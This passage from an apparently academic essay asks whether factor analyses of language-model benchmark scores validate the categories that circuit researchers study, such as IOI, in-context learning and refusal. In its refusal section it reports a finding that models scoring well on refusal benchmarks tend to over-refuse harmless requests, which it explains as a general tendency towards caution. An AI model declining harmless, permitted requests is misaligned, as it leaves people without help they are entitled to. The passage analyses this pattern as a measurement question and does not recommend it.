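| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 1, with 75% of the variance |
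| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 subtasks | 5 |
| *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* | 134 | 8 safety benchmarks | 3, with 77% of the variance |

*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) uses four latent variables. That number depends on which scores and statistical model the researchers use, so it isn't a reliable count of the abilities that language models have.

The larger problem is that factors describe how models differ from one another. Suppose every model adds with one circuit and spells with another, and the two circuits share no parts. Suppose larger models are also better at both tasks, so that three models score 20, 50 and 80 per cent on addition and 30, 60 and 90 per cent on spelling. The scores correlate perfectly and a single factor explains them, although destroying either circuit in any of the models would remove one ability without affecting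 the other. Conversely, an ability that every model has to the same degree produces no factor, because its scores do not vary.

Size does seem to have an effect of this kind. In Kearns's data, an ordinary factor analysis gave one dominant factor, which rose with the number of parameters and accounted for 72 per cent of the shared variance. When he built size into the analysis and allowed for its non-linear effect on scores, the three largest factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 per cent. He concludes that the general ability in earlier work was largely a proxy for size. That is probably too strong, because when he removed the part of each score that size could predict, the average correlation between subtasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. Something other than the number of parameters therefore also raises or lowers models' scores on many subtasks together. It could be the quality of their training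 data, which, like size, is not an ability.

Kearns also applied the prediction test. He estimated factors from 18 subtasks and used them to predict the highest scores on the remaining subtask. The average error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for the components of Ruan and colleagues' method and 3.56 for model size alone. The difference between Kearns's method and Ruan's was not statistically significant. Both methods are therefore useful for prediction, but this does not show that Kearns's factors are the right ones.

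Language models are also a strange population to generalise from. Companies may release only those that do well in internal tests, and the population changes quickly. Many models are near-copies of one another, which is partly why Ilić and Gignac reduced 3,862 models to 591. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), another factor analysis, treats tasks as test items and language models as test-takers, but describes the analogy as mathematical rather than cognitive. That is a sensible way to read all these results, because a circuit belongs to one network, and a factor drawn from hundreds of networks is weak evidence about how computation is divided within any one of them.

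### The categories that circuit researchers use

Only some of this evidence concerns the categories for which researchers have looked for circuits. In the table, "open" means that none of the studies described so far has a clear result.

| Category | Rewording | Agreement | Separation | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Passes within the 15 templates | Open | Open | Weak when both names recur |
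| Recalling the colours of listed objects | Open | Passes across models | Partly passes | Open |
| In-context learning | Passes for the token-loss difference | Fails | Open | Doubtful |
| Refusal | Open | Weak | Passes for general ability, unclear for over-refusal | Open |

The entry on coloured objects comes from Kearns's data, which include a task much like the one that Merullo and colleagues compared with IOI. Scores on this task correlate at 0.93 with scores on a task about penguins in a table, which also involves looking up attributes in a list. The average correlation between subtasks was 0.64, so these two correlate more strongly than most pairs, but because the subtasks generally correlate with each other, the two are only partly distinct from the rest. In-context learning loosely passes the rewording test, because Olsson and colleagues reached the same conclusions with other token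 positions.

Scores on two benchmarks can move in opposite directions even when a single tendency drives both. Desai and colleagues found that models which do well on refusal benchmarks tend to do badly on over-refusal benchmarks, which contain harmless requests that a model should answer. They treat refusal and over-refusal as distinct concepts. But a single tendency towards caution would produce the same pattern, since a more cautious model declines more of both harmful and harmless requests. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* describes a trade-off with over-refusal as part of its refusal factor.

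Researchers have studied IOI heavily, but the category has surprisingly little support. Wang and colleagues used several scores, all of which measured the model's preference for a name at the end of a templated sentence. None of the benchmark studies above includes IOI, although validity studies of such narrow tasks may exist elsewhere. An obvious second measure is to ask the model who received the drink. GPT-2 Small might fail that test only because it is bad at answering questions, so a failure would be ambiguous in the way Cronbach and Meehl warned about.

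A comparison within one model would avoid both this problem and the problem with factors. Researchers could write 50 kinds of distraction, such as an extra sentence, an unusual verb or a third person, and add each to three sets of prompts: IOI with names, IOI with letters, and sequence completion with names. They would record how far each distraction lowers the model's accuracy on each set, and correlate the falls between sets. If the falls correlated at 0.8 for the two IOI sets but at only 0.2 for IOI with names and sequence completion, the distractions that most disturb one version of IOI would also tend to disturb the other. They would have much less tendency to disturb sequence completion, even though it has the same format and also uses names. That would be evidence for treating IOI as one behaviour in GPT-2 Small, whether the model uses circuit A, circuit B or both.
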